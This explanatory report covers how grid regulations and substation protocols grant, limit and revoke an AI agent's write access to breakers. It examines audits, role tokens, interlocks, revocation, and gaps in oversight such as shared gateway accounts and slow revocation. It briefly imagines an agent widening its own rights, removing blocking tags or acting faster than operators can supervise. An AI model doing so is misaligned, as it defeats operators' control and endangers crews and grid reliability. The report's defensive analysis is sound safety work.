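# Write access for AI systems to power-grid controls: how it is granted, limited and withdrawn

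## North American access rules applied to an AI agent

The high-voltage grid in the United States and most of Canada operates under mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and Canadian provinces adopt them by their own procedures. One family of these standards, Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), governs who and what may access the computers that control the grid. NERC wrote the CIP standards for employees, contractors and devices. An AI agent is software built on a machine-learning model that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. It fits none of those categories, so a company that wants to use one has to work out which existing duties apply.

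Suppose a transmission company installs an AI agent on a server in its main control centre and gives it write access to the breakers of several 230 kV substations, meaning it can send commands to open or close them. The agent reads measurements from the energy management system, the software the company uses to monitor and control its network, and decides when to open or close the breakers.

The company must first check which version of each standard is in force, because FERC approved many revisions in 2025 and 2026 and most are not yet binding. In June 2025 it approved CIP-015-1, on monitoring inside control networks. On 19 March 2026, in Order No. 919, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), it approved 11 revised CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 revised ones. Virtualisation means running several software-based computers on the same physical hardware. The same day, FERC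 also approved stronger controls for low-impact systems and a further version of CIP-002 with a new definition of "control center" (FERC notice, 2026).

| Standard | Subject | In force, October 2026 | Approved successor | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Classification of systems | 5.1a | 8 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-003 | Management controls, low-impact systems | 9 | 10, then 11 | 1 July 2028, then 1 July 2029 |
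| CIP-004 | People and access | 7 | 8 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-005 | Network perimeter, remote access | 7 | 8 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-007 | Accounts, patches, logs | 6 | 7.1 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-010 | Change control | 4 | 5 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-013 | Suppliers | 2 | 3 | 1 July 2028 |
| CIP-015 | Monitoring inside the network | none | 1, then 2 | 1 October 2028, then 1 October 2029 |

The future dates come from Coyne (2026), *Standards Update*, a presentation by an executive of Texas RE, the regional body that enforces the standards in Texas. Law firms' summaries differ on the date for the virtualisation package, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives as 1 April 2028. Coyne's date of 1 July 2028 is correct, because the order took effect on 26 May 2026 and the package becomes enforceable on the first day of the first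 calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months later. Companies may adopt the new versions six, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect if they notify their regional body.

### Whether the agent is a BES Cyber Asset

CIP duties depend on the harm a device could cause. NERC's glossary defines a BES Cyber Asset as a programmable electronic device whose failure, degradation or misuse could, within 15 minutes, harm equipment whose loss would affect the reliable operation of the bulk electric system (BES). The BES is, roughly, the transmission network at 100 kV and above and the larger generators connected to it. The 15 minutes start when the device should have acted, acted wrongly or failed to act. The definition excludes redundancy of the affected equipment, so a company may not argue that a parallel line would have carried the load.

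The definition applies to devices, including the software and data in them. Strictly speaking, the company therefore classifies the server on which the agent runs, and the rules cover the agent as part of the server's contents. The server in the example almost certainly meets the test, because an intruder who took it over, or an agent that misread its task, could open a 230 kV breaker in seconds. The company could argue that losing the agent would harm nothing within 15 minutes, since staff could still switch breakers by hand, but the potential for misuse is enough to meet the test. For the same reason, software with direct write access to transmission equipment will nearly always meet it.

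Agents that only advise are harder to classify. Drafting next week's maintenance plan has no effect within 15 minutes, but recommending switching steps to a person who follows them at once may well have one. The guidance attached to CIP-002 also counts situational awareness (the operators' picture of the grid's current state) among the functions that matter for reliability. A company therefore cannot safely assume that requiring a person to click to confirm takes the agent's server out of scope. Some systems also have a gate, a check outside the AI model that every command must pass before it reaches equipment. The gate's server needs its own classification, because whoever controls the gate can release a harmful command or block a necessary one.

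Once a device meets the 15-minute test, the company groups it into a BES Cyber System and rates the system as high, medium or low impact, depending on the facility. Control centres of reliability coordinators and of the larger transmission operators rate high, while many substations rate medium or low. Many of the same rules can also apply to an agent that doesn't meet the test. If its server is on the same protected network as a BES Cyber System, the server counts as a Protected Cyber Asset.

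Much of the grid is outside these rules. NERC's *CIP-004-7*, the standard on personnel and access now in force, imposes no duties on a company with only low-impact systems. It applies to a distribution company only if the company has particular equipment, such as systems that shed 300 MW or more of load, under common control and "without human operator initiation", as part of a required load-shedding programme. That wording dates from a time when automatic load shedding meant a relay with fixed settings, but nothing in it would exclude an agent that ran such a system. An agent that moves load between ordinary neighbourhood feeders would normally be outside all the CIP standards, and the company would have to set its own rules.

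### Duties that attach to people

CIP-004 governs access to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk "from individuals accessing BES Cyber Systems", and most of its clauses refer only to individuals.

| Duty | Interval or deadline | Whom or what the wording covers | Effect on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security awareness | Every calendar quarter | Personnel with access | None |
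| Training on nine subjects | Before access, then every 15 months | People with access | None |
| Identity check and seven-year criminal record check | Before access, renewed within seven years | Individuals, including vendors' staff | None |
| Authorisation by need | No fixed interval | Electronic access | Applies |
| Check that access holders have authorisation records | Every calendar quarter | Individuals | None on a literal reading |
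| Review of accounts, roles and privileges | Every 15 months | All user accounts, groups and roles | Applies |
| Removal of remote and physical access after termination | 24 hours | Individuals | None |
| Removal of unneeded access after a transfer | End of the next calendar day | Individuals | None |
| Removal of remaining personal accounts after termination | 30 days, high impact only | Individuals | None |
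| Change of shared passwords after a departure | 30 days, high impact only | Shared accounts that the person knew | Applies if the agent uses such an account |

The personal duties fit an AI agent poorly, as the background check shows. The company must confirm the person's identity and search criminal records for their current residence and everywhere else they lived for six months or more in the last seven years. A model has no residence or criminal record. Testing it before deployment would serve the purpose of the check better, but CIP-004 does not require such a test. The duties do apply to the people around the agent, so an engineer at the AI supplier who can log in to the server needs the same check and training as an employee, and the company must verify that the supplier's checks meet the standard. However, NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) points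 out that the training programme must be appropriate to individual roles, so a vendor who needs only occasional remote access need not study every subject.

Two of the duties that do apply are useful. The company must authorise electronic access based on need, which it defines itself. It can therefore apply least privilege, the principle that a user or program gets only the rights its task requires, such as operating specific breakers at specific substations. In the 15-month review, the company then checks whether each account still has the correct privileges. An agent with its own account and role is listed separately in that review. If the agent uses a human operator's login, the review will show only the operator, whose access is properly authorised, and the logs will attribute the agent's commands to a person who may not have known of them.

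Fifteen months is also a long interval for software whose supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. The duty to authorise access does not apply in "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", NERC's term for emergencies such as natural disasters, equipment failures and cyber attacks. This exception lets a company bring in outside help during a storm without paperwork. NERC does not limit it to people, so a company that wants to keep an agent from gaining wider access during an emergency has to write that limit into its own procedures.

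The best-known deadline in CIP-004 is the 24-hour rule for departing employees and contractors. The company must start removing the person's unescorted physical access to protected sites and interactive remote access when the person leaves, and finish within 24 hours of the termination action. It does not have to delete the accounts in that time, only make them unusable from outside. NERC's explanation of the next version exempts physical access at remote sites without an outside data connection, where a change to physical security may require a visit.

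These rules set no deadline for switching off an agent, because their time limits start with a personnel decision, such as a dismissal, which does not apply to software. If the engineer who looks after the agent leaves, the company must remove the engineer's access within 24 hours, but the agent keeps running. If the engineer knew the password of a shared account that the agent uses, the company has 30 days to change it on a high-impact system, or longer if it documents that operating conditions require a delay. This clause sets no deadline for medium-impact systems. Even if a company applied the 24-hour limit to an agent by analogy, it would be far too long, since an agent that sends one command a minute would send 1,440 in that time. A suitable limit would run from the decision to withdraw access until no further command from the agent can take effect, and for breakers it would have to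 be a matter of seconds.

### Duties that attach to software, accounts and suppliers

CIP-005 applies more directly to the agent because it governs connections. The company must place its networked control systems inside an electronic security perimeter, route outside traffic through identified access points and deny any traffic it has not specifically permitted. It must also record a reason for each permission. An agent outside the perimeter therefore needs explicit permission to connect, which the company can limit to a single protocol and a single server. An agent inside the perimeter can still reach whatever the internal network allows.

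The standard treats remote access by people differently from remote access by machines. A person who connects from outside must go through an intermediate computer, use encryption and pass multi-factor authentication. NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates, and it excludes system-to-system communication. An agent that connects from outside by itself looks much more like system-to-system communication. It could therefore be exempt from the intermediate computer and the second authentication factor, even though it makes the kind of choices those controls exist to guard. A company can impose the same controls voluntarily. Order No. 919 revises the definition of interactive remote access among its 18 changes, so companies should check this interpretation against the new wording before 2028.

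The rule for vendor connections is stricter and also covers system-to-system traffic. The company must be able to see which vendor sessions are active and to disable them. For an agent that a supplier operates from its own premises, this is the nearest thing in the CIP standards to a stop button, but the rule sets no time limit for using it. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that the company runs itself, because there is no vendor session to end. A similar duty has applied to smaller sites since 1 April 2026, when CIP-003-9 took effect, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for part of the Midwest and the Mid-Atlantic. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explains that this version extends to low-impact systems the protections against risky vendor access that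 higher-impact systems already had. CIP-003-11 will add controls that authenticate remote users and protect their authentication information (FERC, 2026).

CIP-007 covers the agent's account and the logging of its activity. The company must keep an inventory of generic accounts, know which individuals can use shared ones, change default passwords, and either limit repeated failed logins or raise an alarm about them. It must log successful and failed logins and signs of malicious code, and keep the logs for at least 90 days. A login record helps show which human operator was at the controls during a shift, but it shows very little about an agent's actions, because the agent may log in once and then send commands for weeks. CIP-007 does not require a record of each command, the measurements the agent had when it chose the command, or the model version that produced it. Most control systems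 record commands for operational reasons, but a company that wants to reconstruct an agent's decision must arrange in advance to keep the measurements and model version too.

Whether a new model version counts as a change under CIP-010 depends on how it arrives. The company must keep a baseline for each system: operating system or firmware, installed commercial and open-source applications with their versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorise and document any departure from that baseline. The main possibilities are these:

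- The company installs a new release of the agent program. The version number in the baseline changes, so this is a change under the standard.
- The company loads new model weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) into the same program. Weights are a data file, and the baseline does not list data files. A company could argue that nothing has changed, but the safer reading treats the weights as custom software and records their version.
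- An engineer edits the agent's written instructions or gives it a new tool. No item in the baseline covers this clearly, though the effect on the agent's commands may be larger than that of a software update.
- A supplier replaces a model that it hosts elsewhere. The company's own servers stay the same, and the company may not know.

Even when the standard plainly applies, it requires less than an engineer would want. Before a change, the company must identify which security controls the change could affect, and afterwards it must verify that they still work. On high-impact systems, it must also first test the change in an environment that resembles the live one, where technically possible. These tests cover ports, passwords and logging, so a new model could pass all of them and still open the wrong breaker. The successor, CIP-010-5, moves away from fixed baselines, and FERC describes the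 revision as broadening change management for systems that no longer sit on specific servers. This may give companies more room to define what counts as a change, and a company with an agent could include changes to its weights, instructions and tools.

CIP-013 requires a plan for supply-chain risk. When buying a system, the company has to address, among other things, how the vendor will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the vendor will notify the company when one of the vendor's staff should lose access, and how the company can verify that software is genuine and unaltered. The list doesn't include notice of changes in a model's behaviour, because it was written before anyone bought such products, but the company can ask for that notice in the contract. Auditors check whether the company has a plan and follows it, not whether the contract contains particular terms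 or the vendor meets them.

From October 2028, CIP-015 will require companies to collect data on traffic inside their networks, detect unusual activity and evaluate what they find. This adds to CIP-005, which protects the edge of the network. The new monitoring would pick up an agent that suddenly contacts a server it has never used, but it would probably miss a wrong breaker command sent by the usual route in the usual format.

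The new versions change how companies handle equipment that cannot meet every one of these requirements. At present a company must apply for a technical feasibility exception and have it approved. Under Order No. 919 it may decide for itself that a requirement exceeds what the system can do, which the standards call "per system capability". NERC's example was a firmware-based "black box" device with few settings. The exception depends on whether a system can perform a required control, such as enforcing a password rule. A server that hosts an AI model normally can, so the model would not qualify merely because its reasoning is hard to inspect. FERC distrusted an exception that companies could grant themselves without oversight, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria that include alternative protection, collect reports on each use and send FERC an annual summary.

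The virtualisation package matters to agents in practice because companies commonly run AI software in virtual machines or containers, which staff can copy, move or rebuild in minutes. The present standards fit this poorly because they count physical devices. The new category of Virtual Cyber Asset lets a company classify the agent's virtual machine. The shared hardware and its management software also become a category, and under the new CIP-004 the people who administer them need checks and training, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026). The law firm warns that shared infrastructure can make a configuration error more damaging. Running the agent and the gate that checks its commands on separate hosts avoids the risk that one error, or one compromised administrator, can disable the gate and let the agent act unchecked.

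### Models hosted in a cloud

Many of the most capable models are available only as a service on the supplier's or a cloud company's servers. The CIP standards do not forbid this, but a utility could hardly prove compliance. If a hosted model can send commands to transmission equipment, the servers that run it plausibly meet the 15-minute test. The utility would then have to identify those servers, place them inside a physical and an electronic perimeter, record their configuration, and document background checks and training for everyone with access to them. A cloud provider moves work among thousands of machines and serves many customers with the same staff. It is unlikely to give one utility a list of its technicians, or to delay a software update until that utility has documented it.

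CIP-004 regulates access to BES Cyber System Information, meaning information that could help an attacker, separately from access to the systems themselves. The company must authorise access to this information by need, verify that access every 15 months and remove it by the end of the next calendar day after a termination. Under NERC's wording, a person has access only if they can both obtain and use the information. A cloud technician who can copy an encrypted file but cannot decrypt it does not count, which makes cloud storage workable. Encryption helps less with a hosted model, because the model normally has to process the information in readable form. A company can still send network data to an outside model for analysis if it controls who at the supplier can see the data. Letting the model send commands back is a much larger step, because it brings the supplier's machines into the control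 system.

NERC's Project 2023-09, on risk management for third-party cloud services, is at an early stage. Coyne lists an informal comment period that ended on 21 August 2026, which comes before any ballot on a finished text. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment explicitly, but FERC replied in Order No. 919 that this was outside the scope of the proceeding. NERC filed its virtualisation package in July 2024, and it becomes enforceable in July 2028. If cloud rules took as long, a text filed in 2027 would bind companies in 2031, although early adoption could shorten the wait. Until cloud rules take effect, a company that wants an agent with write access on the bulk electric system has one reasonably clear route, which is to run the model on its own servers inside its own perimeter. That limits the choice to models whose weights it can obtain.

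### Who may hold the operator's desk

Meeting every CIP requirement would still not make the agent a system operator, a role covered by other standards. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre of a balancing authority, transmission operator or reliability coordinator who operates the bulk electric system in real time or directs its operation. A balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal in its area, a transmission operator runs the transmission network, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region. PER-003 requires all three to staff their real-time operating positions with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate, which a person earns by passing an exam and keeps through continuing training.

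This supports a fairly strong argument that an agent cannot lawfully staff the desk. It is not an individual, it cannot hold the certificate, and a company that left a real-time position to it would violate PER-003. COM-002, on communication between operating staff, supports the same conclusion. An operating instruction is a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. When a person gives one by telephone, the receiver repeats it and the sender confirms the repetition. Another standard requires generator operators and distribution companies to carry out their transmission operator's operating instructions unless safety, equipment limits or the law prevents it. If an agent with a synthetic voice telephoned a power station and told it to reduce output, the station's staff could reasonably doubt that they had received an operating instruction.

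PER-003 governs who fills a position, but it does not require a certified person to send or approve each command. Automatic generation control has adjusted power stations every few seconds for decades while operators watched. Remedial action schemes, which automatically trip equipment after specified events, act too fast for anyone to approve each action, although companies need approval for the schemes themselves under PRC-012. An agent that sends breaker commands through the energy management system, while a certified operator sits at the desk and is responsible for the result, fits this pattern. Under the current wording, a company using such an agent would have a good case that it complies.

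How closely the operator must watch the agent is less certain. PER-003 allows uncertified personnel, typically trainees, to perform reliability tasks under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The provision concerns people, so it does not strictly cover an agent, but it is the nearest comparison in the standards and a sensible minimum. An operator supervising a trainee can see what the trainee is about to do and can take over the controls. If the agent acts faster than the operator can follow, or the operator has no way to stop it, the position has a certified operator who cannot actually supervise the agent. An auditor checking shift rosters and certificates would not detect this, which is a weakness in relying on PER-003 to keep people in control.

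PER-003 does not require certification for staff who run a distribution network, or the dispatch centre of a company that only owns generators, because they are not system operators under NERC's definition. The argument from certification therefore does not apply to those roles. NERC has published a white paper on AI in operations, but it is not binding.

### How an audit would treat the agent

The compliance enforcement authority is normally one of six regional bodies, such as Texas RE or ReliabilityFirst, acting under NERC. FERC can also enforce the standards itself. Regional bodies audit reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators at least every three years, and other companies according to risk. Between audits, they use spot checks, self-certifications and data requests. Companies submit much of their evidence electronically before an audit. Auditors then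 select samples, request the supporting records and interview staff.

For most CIP requirements the evidence has two parts: a written process and dated proof that the company followed it. NERC gives examples of suitable evidence. For the quarterly check, a company might compare the list of people it has authorised with the list of accounts on the system. For removal of access, it might show a signed form and logs proving that the person no longer has access. For the 15-month review, it would show all accounts or roles, their privileges and evidence that these suit the "work function performed by people assigned to each account". The review otherwise applies to an agent's account without difficulty, but this wording is written for accounts assigned to people. A company with an agent would do well to name an employee who is accountable for the account and to write down the agent's function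 as it would in a job description.

The company must keep evidence for three calendar years, and if its last audit was longer ago than that, auditors may ask for other proof that it complied for the whole period since. The burden of proof is on the company. As Morgan Lewis notes, failure to demonstrate compliance will often lead to a finding of non-compliance, and the company remains responsible even when a third party does the work. During an on-site audit, it may need documents from a vendor overnight, and the vendor's specialists may have to explain their controls. An AI supplier that treats its update process as a trade secret could leave the company unable to answer the auditors, so the two should agree on disclosure before signing a contract.

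Penalties depend on the requirement's risk factor, which is medium for most of CIP-004's access duties, and on the violation's severity level. For duties that concern individuals, NERC sets the severity level largely by the number of people affected. Missing a background check for one person is lower severity, and missing it for four or more is severe. For the account review, the level depends on the share of a company's BES Cyber Systems on which privileges turn out to be wrong. It starts at the lowest level and rises when the share exceeds 5%, 10% and 15%. One agent with excessive rights on many systems could therefore produce a severe violation through a single account, but never testing the agent's behaviour would not violate CIP-004.

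The two ratings give a starting range for the penalty, which the regional body adjusts for the company's history, its cooperation and whether it reported the problem itself. Many minor violations end without a fine once the company has corrected them. Federal law caps penalties at a figure that rises with inflation and has exceeded $1.5 million per violation per day since 2024. Settlements are usually far smaller, but penalties for many violations can add up. Under a settlement that NERC filed in 2019, a utility that it did not name agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. A penalty takes effect only after NERC has filed it with FERC, which may review it.

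## Command rights inside the substation

Under the CIP standards, a company authorises access by need and keeps records to prove it, but an authorisation does not block commands that exceed it. If the company allows its AI agent to operate breakers at only one substation, equipment between the agent and every other breaker must be able to reject the agent's commands. Two families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) provide much of what this requires. IEC 61850 defines how devices in a substation exchange measurements and commands. IEC 62351 adds security to the protocols that grid companies use. Among other things, it promotes role-based access rights in place of "generic passwords shared across all staff", according to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026).

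A command from the control centre passes through several systems before it reaches a breaker, and each can reject it for different reasons. The energy management system (EMS) sends the command to a gateway, a computer at the substation that translates between the control centre's protocol and the substation's own. The gateway passes it to a bay controller or protection relay, which operates the breaker. A bay is the equipment for one line or transformer, and a protection relay trips a breaker when it detects a fault.

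### Select before operate

WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, the documentation for a control-room software product, explains that a program cannot move a switch by writing the desired position into the relay. The program has to use the control services that IEC 61850 defines. Every controllable item has one of the five control models listed in Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. One permits only status readings. The other four combine direct control or select-before-operate with normal or enhanced security. Enhanced security means that the device reports after the operation whether it succeeded. The term "security" here does not refer to protection against intruders.

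With direct control, the device acts on a single message. WinCC OA warns that this cannot prevent conflicts when several clients (the computers that send requests) write at the same time. Select-before-operate with enhanced security avoids such conflicts as follows:

1. The client sends a select request for one breaker and states the position it wants.
2. The device checks that no other client has reserved the breaker and that its own blocking conditions allow the operation. It then reserves the breaker and confirms the selection.
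3. The client sends an operate request with the same details. If they differ from the selection, the device rejects the request.
4. The device repeats its checks, drives the breaker and watches its position. In the sequence for an ABB relay in *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC*, the position code changes from 00 (between positions) to 10 (closed).
5. The device sends a termination message that reports success or failure, and releases the breaker. If the operate request does not arrive within a configured time, the selection expires. The client can also cancel it.

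This sequence protects well against garbled messages and against two operators switching the same breaker at once, but it gives little protection against a bad decision by an AI agent. A human operator traditionally selects a breaker on the screen, looks at what is highlighted and then confirms, which leaves time to notice a mistake. An agent can send both requests within a fraction of a second, and the standard does not require it to reconsider in between.

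Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* specifies that only the client that selected an item can move it to the next state. If the agent selects a breaker and a person sends the operate request from a different client, the device will reject it. A company that wants human approval therefore has to require it before the select request, in the EMS or in the gate that checks the agent's commands.

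Reservations also create a smaller risk. While an agent holds a selection, other clients cannot operate that breaker, so an agent that repeatedly selects breakers without operating them could obstruct the control room. A short time-out limits how long each reservation lasts, but the company would also need to limit how often the agent may select. Protection trips bypass this sequence, so a reserved breaker still opens when there is a fault.

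### Interlocking and the local/remote switch

An interlock blocks a switching operation that would be dangerous given the positions of nearby switches. For example, a disconnector isolates equipment but cannot safely interrupt load current, so an interlock prevents it from opening while the breaker in series with it is closed. Another interlock prevents an earthing switch from closing onto a line that is still connected. Devices in a digital substation exchange these positions over the local network, using the same fast protocol that carries protection trips.

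Interlocks apply equally to commands from people and AI agents. But an IEC 61850 control request contains a flag that turns on the device's interlock check, and a client can leave it unset. Operators occasionally need to skip the check this way, but an AI agent should not be able to. The company can configure the device to apply the interlock regardless of the flag, if the device supports this, or have the gate reject any request in which the flag is unset.

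The local/remote switch determines which place may issue commands. The panel at the bay has the highest authority, followed by the operator's computer in the substation and then the remote control centre. When a technician turns the bay's switch to local, the device rejects commands from the other two places. When the bay is set to remote but the substation as a whole is set to station control, the control centre still cannot issue commands. The standard also lets a company permit commands from several levels at the same time, which is convenient but weakens the separation between them.

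Turning the switch to local blocks commands from an agent in the control centre without relying on passwords or servers. However, someone may have to drive to the substation to do it, and it also locks out the human operators at the control centre.

Each IEC 61850 command carries an origin field, which records the control level the command came from and whether a person or an automatic function issued it. It can also hold an identifier. If the agent marks its commands as automatic and remote and uses its own identifier, engineers can separate them from the operators' commands in the logs. The client fills in the field itself, though, so the field is evidence of a command's origin only if the device also authenticates the client.

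### Roles for people and software

IEC 62351-8 uses role-based access control to distinguish between users in the control centre, which interlocks and the local/remote switch don't do. Administrators attach rights to roles and then assign users to the roles. In the second edition, which IEC (2026) published in July, users can be people, automated systems or software applications. IEC explicitly includes "software parts operating independent of user interactions". An AI agent can therefore be a user under this standard as written, whereas most of CIP-004's duties apply only to individuals.

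The first version of IEC 62351-8, from 2011, defined seven roles:

| Role | Main rights on a device | Consequence if an AI agent holds the role |
|---|---|---|
| VIEWER | See which data the device holds | Cannot switch anything |
| OPERATOR | Read values and send control commands | Can open and close breakers |
| ENGINEER | Read values, manage data sets and files, change the configuration | Could alter how protection works |
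| INSTALLER | Read values, write files, change the configuration | Could alter how protection works |
| SECADM (security administrator) | Assign users to roles, change the rights of roles, manage certificates | Could widen its own rights |
| SECAUD (security auditor) | Read security logs | Cannot switch anything |
| RBACMNT (role maintenance) | Change the rights of roles | Could widen its own rights |

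An agent that switches breakers needs the operator role and none of the roles below it in the table. On some devices, however, the operator role can affect protection. Many relays store several groups of settings, and some products let an operator change which group is active. Changing the group can alter the current at which the relay trips, even if the operator cannot edit the settings themselves. Before giving an agent the operator role, a company should check whether the role allows this.

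Role names are also a poor guide to what products permit, since an Operator on one product can have rights that an Operator on another lacks. GE offers Administrator, Supervisor, Engineer, Operator and Observer roles on its relays. In the manual for one of them, *G60 Generator Protection System*, the Supervisor authorises writing, so a second person is involved in changing settings. ABB's circuit-breaker software assigns the protection settings to an Engineer, while an Operator performs basic operations and tests but can also modify the breaker's "fundamental features".

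The 2026 edition still has mandatory roles, but it no longer specifies what each role may do on an IEC 61850 device. IEC moved that mapping to a separate document, IEC 61850-90-19, which was still in preparation when the new edition appeared. Until manufacturers implement it, a company has to compare the rights of each role on each type of device. The standard also lets the company decide who or what receives a role, so the company could make an agent an operator at one substation or at all of them.

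### The access token

A device gets a user's role from an access token, a digitally signed record issued by the company's identity management system. The token contains the role, the issuer, and the dates when it becomes valid and when it expires. It can also include an area of responsibility, such as a single substation. IEC defines five formats. One puts the role inside the user's identity certificate, two use a separate certificate or a web token, and in the other two the device obtains the information from a central server.

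One advantage of giving an AI agent a separate token, rather than a role in its identity certificate, is that the token can expire after minutes while the certificate stays the same. Companies often issue identity certificates for a year or more because replacing them takes work. With a short-lived token, the agent's server has to keep requesting new ones, and the identity system can refuse any request.

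The device first authenticates the user, typically by requiring proof that the user holds the private key for a certificate. It then checks the token's signature, issuer and dates. Next it compares the token's role and area with its own configuration, checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the token, and decides whether the role permits the requested operation. If the token is self-contained, the device can do most of this locally, which matters at a remote substation with an unreliable connection. The date check depends on the device's clock, so a device whose clock is two hours slow will accept a token for two hours after it expires.

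With session-based access, the device checks the token when the client opens a connection. An agent that stays connected can keep sending commands after the token expires, unless the device closes the session at expiry or checks the token again. With message-based access, every command carries its own proof of authorisation, which takes more computing time but suits an agent better.

### Revocation when the server is out of reach

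Sometimes a company has to withdraw a certificate or token before it expires. Usually, the issuer signs a list of withdrawn certificates, called a revocation list, which each device downloads at intervals. A device can instead ask a server about a single certificate when it is used. The current edition of the key management standard, IEC 62351-9 (IEC, 2023), covers both methods, as well as validation by a server on the device's behalf. Fries (2022), in a Siemens presentation, also names lists and online checks as the basis for revocation in IEC 62351.

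Neither method works if the device cannot reach the server. A device with an old revocation list must either accept certificates that were valid on that list or refuse everyone until a new list arrives. If it accepts them, an agent whose access has been withdrawn may still get in. Refusing everyone also locks out human operators, possibly during a storm that has cut the connection. Grid companies put availability first, so there is a good case for letting human operators in on an old list. The case is much weaker for an agent, because staff can do its work by hand. The company should test what each type of device does, since the behaviour may depend on a setting that nobody has checked since installation.

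Short-lived tokens let a company treat agents and operators differently even if the device has only one setting for both. Suppose the devices accept old revocation lists and a substation loses its connection to the revocation server. An agent whose token has eight hours left when the company revokes it can still open new sessions until the token expires. With ten-minute tokens, it can do so for at most ten minutes. Operators can keep longer tokens so that losing the identity system doesn't lock them out.

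Even a ten-minute expiry is far too long for breaker commands, so expiry is only a backstop. The company also needs a faster block in the path of the commands, for instance in the EMS, the gateway or the gate.

### Areas of responsibility and tags in the control room

An EMS can provide that block through its own access controls. Companies divide the network into areas of responsibility and assign each user or workstation to one or more of them. A user can then operate only the equipment in those areas, even if the screen shows the whole network. During a quiet night shift, one operator may take over several areas. If the agent's account is automatically given the same areas as the operator's, the agent can operate more equipment just when fewer people are watching. Companies can avoid this by assigning the agent a fixed area.

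A control-inhibit tag blocks commands to a particular piece of equipment. When a crew works on a line, the system operator tags the breaker in the EMS, which then rejects commands to that breaker until someone removes the tag. Some tags block only closing, so that operators can still disconnect the line in an emergency. An agent should be able to read tags but not remove them. Otherwise it could remove a tag that blocks its task.

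A tag exists only in the EMS. If a command reaches the substation by another route, such as an engineering workstation or a second control system, the breaker will respond as if there were no tag. Crews therefore also isolate and earth the line and physically lock the equipment, rather than relying on a software tag alone for their safety.

### One agent, three commands

Suppose an agent has the operator role for Substation A. Its EMS account covers only that substation, and the EMS presents the agent's own token to each device. The agent tries to open a feeder breaker at Substation A, then a breaker at Substation B. Finally, it tries to raise the trip current of a relay at Substation A from 600 to 900 amperes.

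| Command | EMS | Device that checks role tokens | Older device behind a shared gateway account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker at A | Allows it if there is no tag | Allows it if the interlock and local/remote switch permit | Same |
| Open the breaker at B | Refuses: outside the agent's area | Refuses: the token does not cover B | Accepts it if the command arrives |
| Change the setting at A | Normally offers no such command | Refuses: the operator role does not include it | Depends on the relay's password and configuration |

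In normal operation the EMS stops the breaker command for Substation B, so the device never receives it. The device's own check matters when a command bypasses the EMS, for example because an intruder has copied the agent's token or an engineer has connected the agent's server directly to the substation network. The relay's rejection of the setting change matters for the same reason. If the relay accepted 900 amperes, nothing would happen at first, but a later fault that drew 800 amperes would no longer trip the breaker.

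If a crew were working on the feeder at Substation A, the tag would make the EMS reject the first command too, although the role, the area and the interlock all permit it. Without a tag, none of the layers in the table would stop the command, even if the feeder carried 40 MW and the company meant the agent to interrupt no more than 10 MW. The agent has the right to open the breaker, the interlock checks only switch positions, and the device would correctly report success.

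### What device rights cannot enforce

The last column of the table describes a large amount of equipment. The basic versions of the common telecontrol protocols, IEC 60870-5-104 and DNP3, do not identify the individual user who sent a command. Security extensions exist or are under development for both protocols, but they help only where the devices at each end support them. Even newer equipment can arrive with its checks switched off. According to ABB's *REX610 Cyber Security Deployment Guideline*, a setting called "remote override" is on by default, and until someone disables it, the control system can send the relay commands without a password. Engineering software always needs a username and password, even to read the relay's configuration.

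A substation gateway commonly logs in to every device with a single account, because it translates commands for the whole control centre. The devices therefore apply the same rights to the agent as to the operators, and their logs record only that the gateway opened a breaker. To learn whether a person or the agent gave the command, an investigator must match the time against the EMS log, which is difficult if the clocks differ. Giving the agent its own gateway account, with rights to specific breakers, solves most of these problems without replacing any relays.

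Roles are also coarse. IEC (2018) acknowledged in a technical report that the mandatory roles "are not always sufficient" and proposed a common format for custom ones. IEC also considered constraints that depend on operating conditions rather than on the token, and the 2026 edition lets companies attach combinations of roles and permissions to particular objects. With these features, a company could define an agent role that may open three named breakers and close none. A limit in megawatts is harder because the device would need an up-to-date measurement of the power flow and a rule that uses it. A limit that depends on the rest of the network, such as the loading of a parallel line, needs information that a single relay usually does not have.

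Attribute-based access control bases each decision on several properties of the user, the equipment, the action and the surroundings, including but not limited to the user's role. In *RTS-ABAC*, Gstür, Keppler and colleagues (2026) built a version for substations that includes properties that change over time. Small computers placed between each device and the network verify every message, while a server makes the complex access decisions for the devices. This can protect old relays that have no user accounts.

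Speed is the main difficulty, since the fastest protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds. In laboratory tests with industrial devices and inexpensive hardware, Gstür and colleagues achieved round trips below 6 milliseconds for up to 99.82% of packets. Even in the best case, about one packet in 550 was slower, which is hardly acceptable for a trip signal unless the device repeats it. Ordinary breaker commands can take half a second or more, so the delay would not matter for an agent, but stale data would. If a rule depends on the present load and the measurement is late, the system must either block a command that may be urgent or decide without the information. Blocking is safer for most agent commands, but it could be wrong for one that relieves an overload. Even a working system would apply only the limits engineers have written down. Predicting how a command will change flows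 elsewhere requires a calculation on a network model, which belongs in the gate.

### How far companies have adopted the standards

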